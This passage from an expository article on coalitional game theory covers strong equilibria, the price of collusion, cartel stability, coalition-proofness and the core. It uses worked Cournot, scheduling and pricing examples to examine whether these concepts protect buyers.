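| 2 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.91 |
| 100 | – | 1 |

For any fixed k, the limit returns to 2 as n grows, so the ability to form coalitions of five makes almost no difference among a thousand providers.

A game with three providers and coalitions of up to two reaches the limit exactly. It has nine jobs, each worth 1:

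| Provider | Jobs in the equilibrium | Jobs in the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 7 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 8 | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 2, 5 | 7, 8, 9 |

Each provider can handle either of its two sets, or part of one, but can't mix them. In the equilibrium, jobs 3, 6 and 9 go undone, so the total is 6 out of a possible 9. If A switches alone, it gets only job 3. If A and B switch together, A gets jobs 1 and 3 and B gets jobs 4 and 6, since C still holds 2 and 5, so the pair still has four jobs. The providers can gain only if all three switch together. The ratio of 9 to 6 is 1.5, which matches the formula for n = 3 and k = 2.

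De Jong and Uetz found no matching example in which the feasible sets come from scheduling jobs on machines, so the worst case there may be milder. They also consider providers who choose one after another, each anticipating the later choices. In general, the worst ratio is still 2, but it falls to about 1.58 if every provider can handle the same sets. Allowing coalitions of five among ten providers has a similar effect.

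### A limit for strong equilibria in other games

In most games, a coalition's deviation also changes outsiders' payoffs. Bachrach, Syrgkanis, Tardos and Vojnović prove a limit on the welfare loss in many such games in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*. They use strong equilibrium, where a coalition deviates only if every member gains, and assume that payoffs are never negative.

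Let W(s) be the total payoff in an outcome s, and OPT the best total. Pick a target outcome s\*, and put the players in some order. For each player i, let hᵢ be the outcome in which i and everyone after it play their parts in s\*, while everyone before i still plays s. A game is (λ, μ)-coalitionally smooth if it has a target for which

u₁(h₁) + u₂(h₂) + … + uₙ(hₙ) ≥ λ · OPT − μ · W(s)

for every outcome s and every order of the players. The condition has force when W(s) is low. The players must then be able to collect a good part of OPT by moving to the target, even if some of the others stay behind.

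In such a game, every strong equilibrium has a total of at least λ/(1 + μ) times OPT. The proof chooses the order to suit the equilibrium. Suppose s is a strong equilibrium and all n players consider moving to s\* together. At least one of them would not gain, since otherwise they would go. Call that player 1, so that u₁(s) ≥ u₁(h₁). Now let player 1 stay put and have the other n − 1 consider moving. Again, at least one would not gain, and that one becomes player 2, with u₂(s) ≥ u₂(h₂). Continuing until nobody is left produces one inequality per player. Their sum is

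W(s) ≥ u₁(h₁) + … + uₙ(hₙ) ≥ λ · OPT − μ · W(s),

and moving the last term to the left gives the result. The argument uses a coalition of every size from n down to 1, so it doesn't carry over directly to equilibria that withstand only small coalitions.

A game is smooth in this sense whenever each player can stay out of the game, nobody lowers the total by entering, and each player earns at least what its presence adds to the total. To see why, take any order of the players and let them switch from s to s\* one at a time, starting with the last. After player i switches, its payoff is at least the new total minus what the total would be without i. Without i, the total would be no higher than it was just before the switch, when i was still playing its part in s, so i's payoff is at least the rise in the total caused by its switch. These rises add up to OPT − W(s), so λ and μ are both 1 and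 every strong equilibrium reaches at least half of OPT. If players earn only a fraction γ of what they add, the guarantee falls to γ/(1 + γ).

Nash equilibria in this class can lose far more, up to a factor of n. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* illustrates the difference with four friends in a line, A, B, C and D, who each have one unit of effort to spend on joint projects with their neighbours. Partners share the proceeds equally. The A–B and C–D projects yield 1 each, however much effort they receive. The B–C project yields 100, but only if both partners put all their effort into it. If B and C spend their effort elsewhere, neither gains by changing alone, and the group collects 2 out of a possible 102. B and C would both gain by switching together. In games of this type where extra effort never lowers a project's value, every strong equilibrium reaches at least half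 of the optimum.

Cournot sellers fall outside the class if the total includes only their profits, because a seller that enters a crowded market lowers the price for everyone and reduces joint profit.

### How large the coalitions must be

In the job-picking game, the limit on loss falls a little with each increase in k. In other games, coalitions below a threshold size give no guarantee.

Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2006), in *Strong Price of Anarchy*, study n players who each run one job on one of m machines. A job may take longer on some machines than on others. A player's cost is the load on its machine, which is the total running time of the jobs there. The group's cost is the highest load on any machine, and these ratios divide that cost in the worst equilibrium by its lowest possible value.

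Suppose there are m jobs and m machines. Job 1 takes a hundredth of a second on machine 1 and a full second on any other, job 2 is equally quick on machine 2, and so on. If each job runs on the machine after its own, with job m on machine 1, every load is one second. A job that moves alone to its own machine has to share it with the job already there, so it doesn't gain. It gains only if that job leaves, but that job also gains only if its own machine is vacated, and the same applies to each job in turn until all m have moved. No coalition of up to m − 1 players can therefore make all its members better off, even though every job takes 100 times as long as in the best assignment. Making the jobs quicker on their own machines would make this ratio as large as one likes.

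With n jobs and m machines, the worst ratio is bounded once coalitions of m players are possible. If coalitions can have up to k players, it is at most 2nm/z + 4m, where z is k/m rounded down. For two machines and 100 jobs, coalitions of up to ten leave the worst ratio somewhere between 5 and 88. If coalitions can be of any size, it lies between m and 2m − 1, and for two machines it is exactly 2.

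The proof of the 2m − 1 bound also relies on a group of jobs that would gain by moving. Let T be the best possible highest load. If every job ran on its fastest machine, the loads would add up to at most mT. Consider a set of the busiest machines, chosen so that every job on them also has its fastest machine in the set. If all these machines had loads above mT, their jobs could all gain by moving together to their fastest machines. In a strong equilibrium, at least one machine in the set must therefore have a load of at most mT. The busiest machine's load can exceed that machine's load by at most (m − 1)T, because otherwise a single job would gain by moving.

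If the machines are identical, coalitions hardly help. The worst Nash equilibrium is at most twice as bad as the optimum, and some strong equilibria are nearly that bad when there are many machines.

*Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (2025) reports an even sharper threshold for a model of battery charging over T time steps. When T is greater than 2, the loss is unbounded if coalitions can have at most T − 2 agents. If coalitions can have T − 1 agents and electricity prices rise over time, the best possible total welfare is at most T times the total at equilibrium.

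For one family of games, a computer can calculate the exact limit for each k. In *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) consider agents, such as drones or servers, that choose which resources to use and all pursue the same objective. The value of a resource depends on how many agents use it. To compare an equilibrium with the optimum, they describe each resource by three counts: the agents that use it only in the equilibrium, only in the optimum, and in both. From these counts, they can calculate the average change in the resource's value when a random group of a given size switches to its choices in the optimum.

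Each possible combination of the three counts gives one linear inequality. The number of inequalities grows with the cube of n, much more slowly than the number of coalitions and joint deviations. Solving a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a linear formula subject to linear constraints, then gives the worst possible ratio. Ferguson and colleagues prove that this ratio is exact for the whole family of games.

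In another simulation, 25 agents chose among 100 resources, with groups of one to five revising their choices together. Larger groups reached high total values much more regularly. But each of their revisions required more computation, and smaller groups could reach modest values with less.

Unlike rival sellers, these agents are designed to work together toward a common objective. A group that improves its own result therefore improves everyone's, so more cooperation can only help.

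### Coalitions that have already formed

All the limits so far concern outcomes that no coalition wants to leave, so a higher k can only improve the worst case. However, if firms have already merged or handed control to a common program, each group acts as one player against the others, and the result may be an equilibrium that didn't exist before.

Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler introduced a measure for this situation, the price of collusion, in 2006. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (2015) defines it as the worst equilibrium cost after the players have formed separate coalitions, divided by the worst equilibrium cost without coalitions. A value above 1 means the coalitions have raised the worst equilibrium cost.

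Collusion may well reduce delays in road traffic. Suppose drivers can choose between a highway that always takes 60 minutes and a shortcut that takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it. Drivers who decide separately all take the shortcut, because it is never slower, and everyone needs 60 minutes. If two companies each control half of the cars, each company takes into account that its own cars slow each other down. In equilibrium, each sends a third of all traffic down the shortcut. The average trip then takes 46.7 minutes, so the price of collusion is 46.7/60, or about 0.78. A single company would split the traffic evenly, and the average trip would take 45 minutes.

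If a company sends a share q of all traffic down the short cut and the others send a total of R, it saves q(1 − R − q) hours compared with the highway, which is the same formula as a seller's profit in the Cournot market. In both cases, a coalition gains by restraining itself, either by sending less traffic down the short cut or by selling less. However, everyone affected by the traffic is a player, whereas the sellers' restraint takes money from buyers, who are not players.

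Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang prove in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* that the price of collusion is at most 1 in a large class of road networks. In these networks, all traffic has the same origin and destination, routes are joined end to end or side by side, and delays rise at a steady or increasing rate with traffic. They also point out that with several origins and destinations, the price of collusion can exceed 1 even when delays rise in proportion to traffic. A coalition may then shift its cars onto roads that other people need.

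Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2009) note in the published version of *Strong price of anarchy* that the price of collusion can, in general, be arbitrarily high. This can happen in the two-seller pricing game if we add a third player, a retailer that makes no decisions and earns X when both sellers price low and nothing when both price high. Without a coalition, the total payoff is 0.4 + X. If the sellers act as one, they price high and the total is 1.2. For payoffs, the price of collusion has to be the total without the coalition divided by the total with it, which here is (0.4 + X)/1.2. It is 7 when X is 8, and it grows without limit as X does.

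Zai and Berry (2026) define the price of collusion differently in *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum*, which studies wireless companies that share radio frequencies. Their measure is social welfare in the Nash equilibrium divided by social welfare when all the companies maximize their joint revenue. It compares competition with a single cartel of all the companies, whereas the 2006 measure allows any division into coalitions and takes the worst equilibrium in each case.

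Zai and Berry read a price of collusion above 1 as a loss imposed on consumers, but consumers can also lose when it is below 1. This happens in their price-setting model when all the companies share one band with a bandwidth of 1 and welfare is revenue plus users' surplus. Competition drives the price to zero, half of the potential users join, and the band becomes crowded. Revenue is zero and users' surplus is 0.125. A cartel charges 0.5, serves a quarter of the potential users, and earns 0.125, while users' surplus falls to 0.031. Welfare rises from 0.125 to 0.156, so the price of collusion is 0.8, although users have lost three quarters of their surplus.

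### Existence, and whose payoffs count

The two-seller pricing game has no strong equilibrium to which a limit could apply, and Andelman, Feldman and Mansour observe that most games have none. In one game they studied, players build a network by buying links to one another. If a link costs between 1 and 2 units of distance and there are at least six players, no outcome is stable against coalitions of three.

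A strong equilibrium may exist only because players are barred from randomizing. When three jobs of size 1 run on two identical machines, two of them must share a machine, and each of those two faces a load of 2. If each independently stays with probability 3/4 and otherwise moves to the other machine, their expected load falls to 1.875, so the pair would deviate. Andelman and colleagues prove that with five or more identical machines and more than three equal jobs per machine, no equilibrium can withstand coalitions of four that are able to randomize.

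The outcome with the highest total is stable in the job-picking game, but not in every game. One exception is a game in which the players are points in a network who choose colours and want to differ from their neighbours. Earlier work had proved that the best colourings in this game withstand coalitions of up to seven players, and researchers had conjectured that they withstand coalitions of any size. *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* (2026) disproves the conjecture for three or more colours by constructing networks in which a larger coalition would abandon a best colouring.

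*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* also offers a guarantee for games without strong equilibria. A random coalition forms in each round, with small sizes more likely, and switches to the strategies that maximize its members' total payoff. In a (λ, μ)-coalitionally smooth game, the long-run average total is at least λ/(1 + μ) times OPT, divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 10 players, the divisor is about 2.9.

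The two-seller pricing game is smooth with λ = 1/2 and μ = 0, so this result guarantees at least a third of the maximum joint profit. The actual average is higher, at 0.87, or 72% of the maximum. The procedure picks a single seller two thirds of the time and the pair one third of the time. In the long run, both prices are high in a third of rounds, only one is high in another third, and both are low in the rest.

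That maximum is the profit the sellers would earn as a cartel. The theorems on job picking and smooth games define value as the sum of the players' payoffs, the scheduling results use the highest cost to any player, and Ferguson and colleagues use an objective that all the agents share. When only the sellers are players, a guarantee of a third or a half of the best total applies to their combined profits.

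## Whether the limits protect buyers

### What a guaranteed total does to the price

When the only players are sellers, the theorems on total value guarantee them a share of the monopoly profit, which works against buyers. In the Cournot market, sellers' joint profit at price p is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the price is 0.5. If sellers are guaranteed half of that peak, p(1 − p) must be at least 0.125, so the price must be at least 0.146. In the Nash equilibrium with ten sellers, the price is only 0.091. The guarantee therefore rules out that equilibrium and caps buyers' surplus at 0.364, below the 0.413 they would get in it. If the price of anarchy were exactly 1, the guarantee would allow only the monopoly price.

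Adding buyers' surplus to the total makes the guarantee limit how high the price can go, but the protection is weak. Profit plus surplus equals (1 − p²)/2, which is largest at a price of zero. A guarantee of half the maximum allows any price up to 0.707, which is above the monopoly price of 0.5. At the monopoly price, the total is three quarters of the maximum, but buyers get only a quarter of the surplus they would get at a price of zero. A higher price reduces the total only through lost sales, because money that moves from buyers to sellers still counts toward it. To keep the price at or below 0.1, the guarantee would have to be 99% of the maximum.

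Some theorems come close to protecting buyers. *Competition and Efficiency of Coalitions in Cournot Games with Uncertainty* (Zhang, Johari and Rajagopal, 2015) cites a result that with n identical Cournot sellers, total surplus, including buyers' surplus, falls short of its maximum by at most 1/(2n + 1). For ten sellers the limit is 4.8%, which would still allow a price of 0.218 in the small Cournot market, where the true loss is 0.8%. But these figures assume that every seller acts alone.

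### Coalitions whose rivals do not react

Suppose k of the n sellers form a coalition while each of the others goes on producing 1/(n + 1). The price is then (k + 1)/(n + 1) minus the coalition's output. The coalition earns the most by producing half of (k + 1)/(n + 1), which makes the price

(k + 1)/(2(n + 1)).

Its profit is the square of that price. Before the deviation its members together earned k/(n + 1)², so they have multiplied their joint profit by

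(k + 1)²/(4k).

This factor grows with k, so no smaller coalition has a larger proportional gain. The Nash outcome is therefore an α-approximate k-collusion equilibrium with α = (k + 1)²/(4k). No exact k-collusion equilibrium exists for k ≥ 2, because it would have to be a Nash equilibrium, and any pair of sellers can improve on the market's only Nash equilibrium.

Buyers can lose a lot even when sellers gain little by colluding. For pairs, α is 1.125, so the Nash outcome looks nearly stable. But with ten sellers, a pair that colludes for this 12.5% gain raises the price by half, from 0.091 to 0.136. The pair gains 0.002, and the other eight gain 0.033 because they sell as much as before at the higher price. Buyers lose 0.040, about 19 times what the pair gains.

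The limit for the job-picking game also fails here. With ten sellers, k = 2 and α = 1.125, its formula gives a limit of 2.01, but the monopoly profit is 3.03 times the equilibrium profit. The proof relied on outsiders keeping exactly what they had, whereas a Cournot coalition changes the price that every seller gets.

### Coalitions whose rivals react

If the outsiders adjust, the coalition becomes one of n − k + 1 competing sellers. The price is 1/(n − k + 2), and the coalition's profit is the square of that. It gains only if k(n − k + 2)² is less than (n + 1)². With ten sellers, (n + 1)² is 121, while k(n − k + 2)² is 128 for a coalition of eight and 81 for a coalition of nine, so at least nine must join. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) pointed out in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* that a merger can reduce the participants' joint profit, a result now known as the merger paradox. This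 happens because rivals produce more when the merged firm cuts output to raise the price.

*Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2014) gives the break-even size for n sellers as (2n + 3 − √(4n + 5))/2. This is at least 80% of the sellers, and the share approaches 100% as n grows. Out of a hundred sellers, at least 92 would have to join.

They also consider a coalition that commits to its output before the other sellers choose theirs. The table compares the three cases for ten sellers. Each cell gives the price, followed by the coalition's profit as a multiple of what its members earned in the Nash equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium price was 0.091.

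| Sellers in the coalition | Others keep their output | Others adjust at the same time | Coalition commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.136; 1.13 | 0.100; 0.61 | 0.056; 1.68 |
| 5 | 0.273; 1.80 | 0.143; 0.49 | 0.083; 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.409; 2.53 | 0.250; 0.95 | 0.167; 1.26 |
| 9 | 0.455; 2.78 | 0.333; 1.49 | 0.250; 1.68 |
| 10 | 0.500; 3.03 | 0.500; 3.03 | 0.500; 3.03 |

Whether a coalition profits is often a poor guide to whether it harms buyers. When the other sellers adjust at the same time, a merger of eight sellers reduces their combined profit but still nearly triples the price. That loss deters only mergers whose sole purpose is a higher price, and firms also merge to save costs. A pair that commits to its output first produces more so that its rivals cut back, which benefits both the pair and the buyers. A coalition that commits first raises the price above the Nash level only if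 it contains more than (n + 1)/2 of the n sellers.

Coalitions of sellers can also help buyers when output is uncertain. Zhang, Johari and Rajagopal study producers, such as wind farms, that promise deliveries in advance and pay a penalty if they fall short. Small producers protect themselves by promising too little, and the resulting loss doesn't disappear as their number grows. A group can offset one member's calm day with another's windy one, so it can safely promise more. Groups of roughly √N producers, where N is the number in the market, bring total welfare close to its maximum while having little power over the price. Bringing output close to its best level takes larger groups, of roughly N^(2/3) producers.

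### Cartels that members can leave

A profitable cartel may still break up, because a seller usually does better outside it. When nine of ten sellers collude and the tenth adjusts, the tenth earns 0.111, as much as the whole cartel, while each cartel member earns 0.012.

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, turned this observation into a test. Let M(k) be the profit of each member of a cartel of k firms, and F(k) the profit of each firm outside it. The cartel is stable if

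- F(k − 1) ≤ M(k), so that no member gains by leaving, and
- M(k + 1) ≤ F(k), so that no outsider gains by joining.

No cartel passes this test in a Cournot market with three or more sellers. A member that leaves the cartel of nine raises its profit from 0.012 to 0.0625, and one that leaves a cartel of all ten raises its profit from 0.025 to 0.111.

In the model that d'Aspremont and his co-authors study, the cartel sets the price, and outsiders take it as given and produce until their marginal cost reaches it. With finitely many identical firms, such a market always has a stable cartel. One can be found by starting with a cartel of one firm, which has no reason to leave because it earns more than it would under full competition. If an outsider would gain by joining, it joins. No member of the larger cartel then wants to leave, because the firms are identical and leaving would reverse a move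 that was just profitable. This repeats until no outsider wants to join or none remain.

A stable cartel can be too small to raise the price much. In one example with n firms, demand at price p is n(1 − p), and each firm's cost of producing q units is q²/2. If there are at least four firms, the only stable cartel has three members. A cartel of k firms sets a price of 2n²/(4n² − k²). With ten firms, the stable cartel therefore raises the price from 0.5 to 0.512, while a cartel of all ten would raise it to 0.667. With four firms, the stable cartel raises the price to 0.582.

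The order of moves matters again. Chakrabarti et al. (2020) note that later work found stable cartels that commit to a quantity before the outsiders compete as Cournot sellers. In the ten-seller market, such a cartel has six members, and the price is 0.1, which is 10% above the Nash level.

These results assume that the remaining members stay together when one leaves. If they disband instead, a seller leaving the cartel of ten would earn only 0.008, so it would stay. Currarini and Marini show that under this rule, any cartel with more than the break-even number of members is safe from individual departures. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, assume neither response. A coalition that breaks away must instead predict which further break-ups would follow, counting only those that would themselves last.

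Permanent commitments remove most of the protection for buyers. Currarini and Marini describe a model by Francis Bloch in which sellers take turns proposing coalitions that can't dissolve once formed. With ten sellers, the first stays out because it expects the others to merge. The remaining nine then merge, because the merger would be unprofitable if another seller stayed out. The price rises to 0.333, and buyers lose almost half of their surplus.

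A market may also contain more than one cartel. d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz (1986), in *On the Stability of Collusion*, divide the Cournot sellers into two cartels. With ten sellers, two cartels of five charge 0.333, and no seller gains by switching cartels. But a member that left to sell alone would earn 0.0625 instead of 0.022. Khan and Peeters (2023) examine markets with slightly different products and require stability against both moves, as well as against independent firms starting a new cartel. They find that allowing for several cartels markedly changes the conclusions about stability.

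### Agreements that nothing enforces

If sellers can talk but can't bind themselves, coalition-proofness is the relevant condition, and the Cournot–Nash outcome satisfies it. Bernheim and Whinston proved this in 1987, and Delgado and Moreno (2004), in *Coalition-proof supply function equilibria in oligopoly*, use the same kind of argument. It proceeds by induction on the number of sellers:

1. A single seller already produces its most profitable quantity, so it has no better plan.
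2. Suppose the claim holds for every market of this kind with fewer than n sellers, however large the demand. Take n sellers in Nash equilibrium and fix the output of all but k of them, where k is less than n. The k sellers now face a smaller Cournot market in which the price is (k + 1)/(n + 1) minus their own output. In its Nash equilibrium each produces 1/(n + 1), which is what each produces already. By assumption, then, these k sellers have no deviation that is both profitable and self-enforcing.
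3. That leaves a deviation by all n sellers. They would keep to a new plan only if no seller gained by abandoning it alone, so the plan would have to be a Nash equilibrium. The market has only one, and they are already in it.

In the pair that cuts its combined output to 0.136, each seller produces 0.068, but either would earn more by producing 0.102 if the other kept to the plan. That is more than each produced before the agreement. A cartel in a market that operates only once therefore breaks down unless something enforces its agreement.

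### Markets with several equilibria

The last step of the proof works because the Cournot market has a single Nash equilibrium. When a game has several, sellers who talk can agree on the one they like best, and coalition-proofness often selects it. The whole-number pricing game from the opening section has two equilibria, at prices of 0 and 1. The pair can move from 0 to 1 and stay there. They can't sustain a price of 2, because a seller that cut its price back to 1 would raise its profit from 4 to 5. Only the equilibrium at 1 is therefore coalition-proof.

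Milgrom and Roberts, in *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, give a general condition for this. Suppose each player wants to choose a higher action when the others do, and benefits when the others' actions are higher. Then only the highest equilibrium survives joint deviations that no members of the coalition have reason to abandon. Sellers of slightly different products usually fit this description, because when a rival raises its price, a seller gains customers and can profitably charge more. If such a market has several equilibrium prices, communication leads to the highest.

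Delgado and Moreno find much the same in markets where each firm submits a schedule of how much it will sell at each price, as in many electricity markets. If no firm may offer less at a higher price, any price above the competitive level, up to and including the Cournot price, can be a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium price depends on how steeply offers rise with the price. If one seller holds back output to raise the price, rivals with rising schedules sell more, so the price rises little. In the ten-seller market, the equilibrium price is 0.0099 when schedules rise one for one with the price. It is 0.091 when every seller offers a fixed quantity whatever the price, because rivals don't replace the output a seller holds back.

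With linear demand and at least three identical sellers, the Cournot outcome is the only coalition-proof outcome. Every seller earns more there than in any other equilibrium, so all of them would agree to move to it, and no coalition would then have a self-enforcing way to do better. If sellers can communicate, buyers therefore face the highest of the prices that were possible without communication.

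The Cournot outcome is always coalition-proof in this model, but it is not always the only outcome that is. With two sellers, a price of 0.25 is also coalition-proof, alongside the Cournot price of 0.333. With three sellers, a lower-priced outcome can also be coalition-proof if demand is curved in a certain way or if the sellers' costs differ enough. Buyers' protection also depends on the ban on downward-sloping schedules. Without it, each seller could promise to sell more if the price fell, which would make undercutting pointless, and even the monopoly price could be a Nash equilibrium.

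Coalitions can also bring prices down. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2004), in *Coalition-proof Bertrand equilibria*, study price competition in which a firm must serve every customer who comes, and prove that with identical firms exactly one equilibrium is coalition-proof. Suppose ten sellers face the demand 1 − p and each has a cost of q²/2 for producing q. Any common price from 0.048 to 0.355 is a Nash equilibrium, because a seller who undercut the others alone would have to serve the whole market at great expense. But two sellers can undercut the others together and split the customers. At a price of 0.35, this would triple their profits, and neither would want to undercut the other. The only coalition-proof price is about 0.095, close to the competitive price of 0.091. At any higher equilibrium price, some group of sellers can profitably undercut the rest and stay together, while at any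 lower one all ten would agree to charge more.

Potential competitors can push the price down further. *Free Entry Bertrand Competition* (Roy Chowdhury, 2009) models a market that new firms can enter freely. The only coalition-proof price in that market is the lowest equilibrium price, which just covers the active firms' average cost.

### When buyers can join coalitions

In all these models, coalitions consist only of sellers. The core, a concept from cooperative game theory, allows coalitions of both buyers and sellers. It is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for its own members using only what it controls.

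The core protects buyers only if they count as players. Currarini and Marini apply it to Cournot sellers alone and find that it contains either the industry-wide cartel or nothing, so it never contains the competitive outcome. Any smaller arrangement fails because all the sellers together could earn the monopoly profit and share the gain. The cartel is in the core if the remaining sellers would disband when one left, but not if they would stay together.

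If buyers in the ten-seller market can also join coalitions, every seller gets nothing in the core and buyers get the full 0.5. Each seller can produce any amount at no cost, so any nine could serve all the buyers without the tenth. If a seller received any profit, everyone else could leave it out and divide that profit among themselves. The same holds with only two sellers, so buyers do better in the core with two sellers than in the Nash equilibrium with ten.

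In other markets, the core contains many outcomes when there are few traders, and it shrinks as the number of traders grows. Francis Edgeworth argued in 1881 that only competitive outcomes remain in the limit. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved this in 1963, under standard assumptions, for economies with any number of goods and types of trader.

The production model of d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz can show why. It has r workers, who each own one unit of labour, and r capital owners, who each own one unit of capital and buy labour. Suppose a group's output is the square root of the product of its labour and capital, so that one worker and one capital owner produce 1 together. With one of each, every division of the output is in the core, because neither can produce anything alone. With two of each, suppose every worker gets 0.7 and every capital owner gets 0.3. Two capital owners and one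 worker could produce √2, about 1.41, but they receive a total of 1.3, so they would break away.

| Traders on each side | Worker's pay in the core |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.414 to 0.586 |
| 3 | 0.449 to 0.551 |
| 10 | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| 100 | 0.499 to 0.501 |

With more traders, a coalition can leave out one overpaid worker and lose very little output per head. This limits each worker's pay to roughly what one more worker adds to output, which is 0.5, the competitive wage.

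Such bargaining also defeats a partial cartel. Suppose a fraction k < 1 of the workers form a cartel whose members get s each, while other workers get u and capital owners get c. An outside worker and a capital owner can produce 1 by themselves, so u + c must be at least 1. Output per pair is also 1, so ks + (1 − k)u + c = 1, and therefore k(s − u) = 1 − (u + c). The right-hand side can't be positive, so cartel members get no more than the workers outside. d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz prove a more general version in which both sides may have cartels, as long as neither side is fully organised. But in the Cournot market, a cartel of nine out of ten more than triples the price, because buyers there can only decide how much to buy.

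### Who could organise the buyers

The obvious objection is that shoppers don't form coalitions. They are numerous and don't know one another, and each has little to gain. The size of the coalition they would need can be calculated for the Cournot market. Suppose n sellers charge p and split the sales equally. One seller and a representative group of buyers can do better by themselves if the group contains more than a fraction

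2(1 − p)/(n(2 − p))

of all buyers. With ten sellers charging the monopoly price, this is one buyer in fifteen, or about 67,000 in a market of a million. At prices near zero, it is one in ten.

The core therefore assumes that buyers are highly organised. Free riding can also weaken buyers' groups, as it does sellers' cartels, because a buyer who stays out may get the lower price without helping to negotiate it. Large firms buying from a few suppliers fit the theory much better than households do.

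However, the 67,000 buyers needn't find one another if they already use the same intermediary. Hospitals have long bought supplies through joint purchasing organisations. A shopping platform, or a company that runs buying programs of the kind Xie models, could likewise ask sellers to compete for all its users at once. The bloc could guarantee the winning seller a certain volume at an agreed price. A seller that simply undercuts its rivals has no such guarantee, because they may match its price the next day and leave it with no more customers than before.

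The intermediary must be able to commit its users' purchases and must act in those users' interest. An intermediary that earns commissions from sellers may prefer high prices, and if the sellers also follow its pricing advice, it becomes a shared adviser that can help them collude. A very large bloc of buyers could also do harm. Zhang, Johari and Rajagopal show that Cournot competition among buyers is equivalent to competition among sellers, so a dominant group of buyers can hold back purchases to push the price down, just as a cartel holds back output to push it up.

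Organised buyers also need a seller that is free to deal with them. If all ten sellers have merged or let the same program set their prices, buyers can't obtain anything without that one player. The core then contains every division of the 0.5, including one in which the buyers keep nothing.

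## Making joint deviation as unattractive as possible

When no outcome withstands every coalition, Liu and colleagues look for the one that coalitions would gain least by leaving, which they call the minimum average-strong equilibrium (MASE). If only sellers count as players, this equilibrium can lead to higher prices.

### The definition

A MASE is usually a lottery. A correlating device carries it out by telling each player its action, like the mediator in the matching-pennies example. For instance, the device can have exactly one of two sellers price low, chosen with equal probability.

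Let π be the lottery and a the actions it draws. A coalition C can ignore the device and play a joint action b of its own while everyone else follows instructions. Its average gain per member is

(1/|C|) · Σ E[uᵢ(b, a₋C) − uᵢ(a)],

where the sum runs over the members i of C, |C| is their number, a₋C stands for the outsiders' instructions, and E is the average over the lottery's draws. Every lottery has some coalition and joint action for which this gain is largest. A MASE is a lottery that makes this largest gain as small as possible.

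Liu and colleagues use the average gain because they assume members can share their gains, and because it lets them compare coalitions of different sizes. If the largest average gain is zero or less, no coalition can raise its total payoff.

When the numbers of players and actions are finite, some lottery makes the largest gain from deviating as small as possible. The gain from each deviation changes smoothly with the lottery's probabilities, so the largest gain is a continuous function of them. The set of possible lotteries is closed and bounded, so by Weierstrass's theorem this function reaches its minimum.

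### The two-seller pricing game

The table gives the average gain from the three deviations that matter in the pricing game.

| Outcome | A alone goes low | B alone goes low | Both go high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A high, B low | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A low, B high | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both low | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The largest gain from deviating is 0.4 if both sellers price high or both price low, and 0.2 if the same seller always undercuts the other. If a coin toss decides who undercuts, the largest gain falls to 0.1. Seller A can gain 0.2 by also pricing low when the toss picks B, which happens half the time, so A gains 0.1 on average. The same is true for B. If both price high instead of following the toss, each also gains 0.1 on average.

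No lottery can do better than the fair coin toss. A deviation picked at random, with probability one half for "both go high" and one quarter for each of the other two, has an expected gain of 0.2 in the top and bottom rows and 0.1 in the middle two. Every lottery therefore leaves at least one deviation with a gain of 0.1 or more, and only the fair coin toss keeps all three at 0.1.

Each seller earns 0.5 on average under the coin toss, compared with 0.2 in the Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues conclude that MASE promotes cooperation in this game. Cooperation may be welcome when the players are prisoners, but among sellers it raises joint profit from 0.4 to 1.0.

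### What happens to buyers

The coalition of all n sellers could always move to the monopoly outcome, so its average gain from deviating is the monopoly profit minus the current joint profit, divided by n. Keeping that gain small requires keeping joint profit high, and only the incentive to undercut limits how high it can be.

The pricing game doesn't specify what buyers pay, but the whole-number pricing market from the opening section does. There, the number of units buyers purchase is 6 minus the lowest price. In one MASE of that market, both sellers charge 1 with probability 0.2, 2 with probability 0.475, and 3 with probability 0.325.

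| Outcome | Average price | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Largest average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1 (Nash equilibrium) | 1 | 5 | 12.5 | 2 |
| MASE | 2.13 | 7.73 | 7.76 | 0.64 |
| Both charge 3 (monopoly price) | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

At the MASE, coalitions can gain less than a third of what they could at the Nash equilibrium, but buyers lose 38% of their surplus.

The result changes if buyers can join coalitions and count as one additional player whose payoff is their surplus. If the price is p, one seller and the buyers can gain 1.5p each on average if that seller gives the goods away and they share the benefit. That makes high prices unstable. In the new MASE, both sellers charge 1 with probability 5/6 and 2 otherwise, so the average price is only 1.17. But if the buyers counted as a thousand separate players, the average gain per player would be tiny, and buyers would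 lose almost all of this protection from high prices. Anyone using MASE to judge a market therefore has to decide who counts as a player and how much weight each player gets.

### Deciding before the draw

A coalition in this definition chooses its joint action before it hears any instructions, and plays that action whatever those instructions turn out to be. The coalitions in Moreno and Wooders have more freedom because they can pool their instructions and plan a different response to each. Heller proves in *All-stage strong correlated equilibrium* that outcomes immune to those plans remain immune when instructions arrive in several stages.

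Coalitions can also form after the instructions arrive, when a member may know that it has the better role. In the pricing game, the seller told to price low expects a payoff of 1, so it would agree to "both high" only for a side payment of at least 0.4. *Correlated equilibria, incomplete information and coalitional deviations* shows that when coalitions can form at this stage, even a two-player game may have no coalition-proof outcome.

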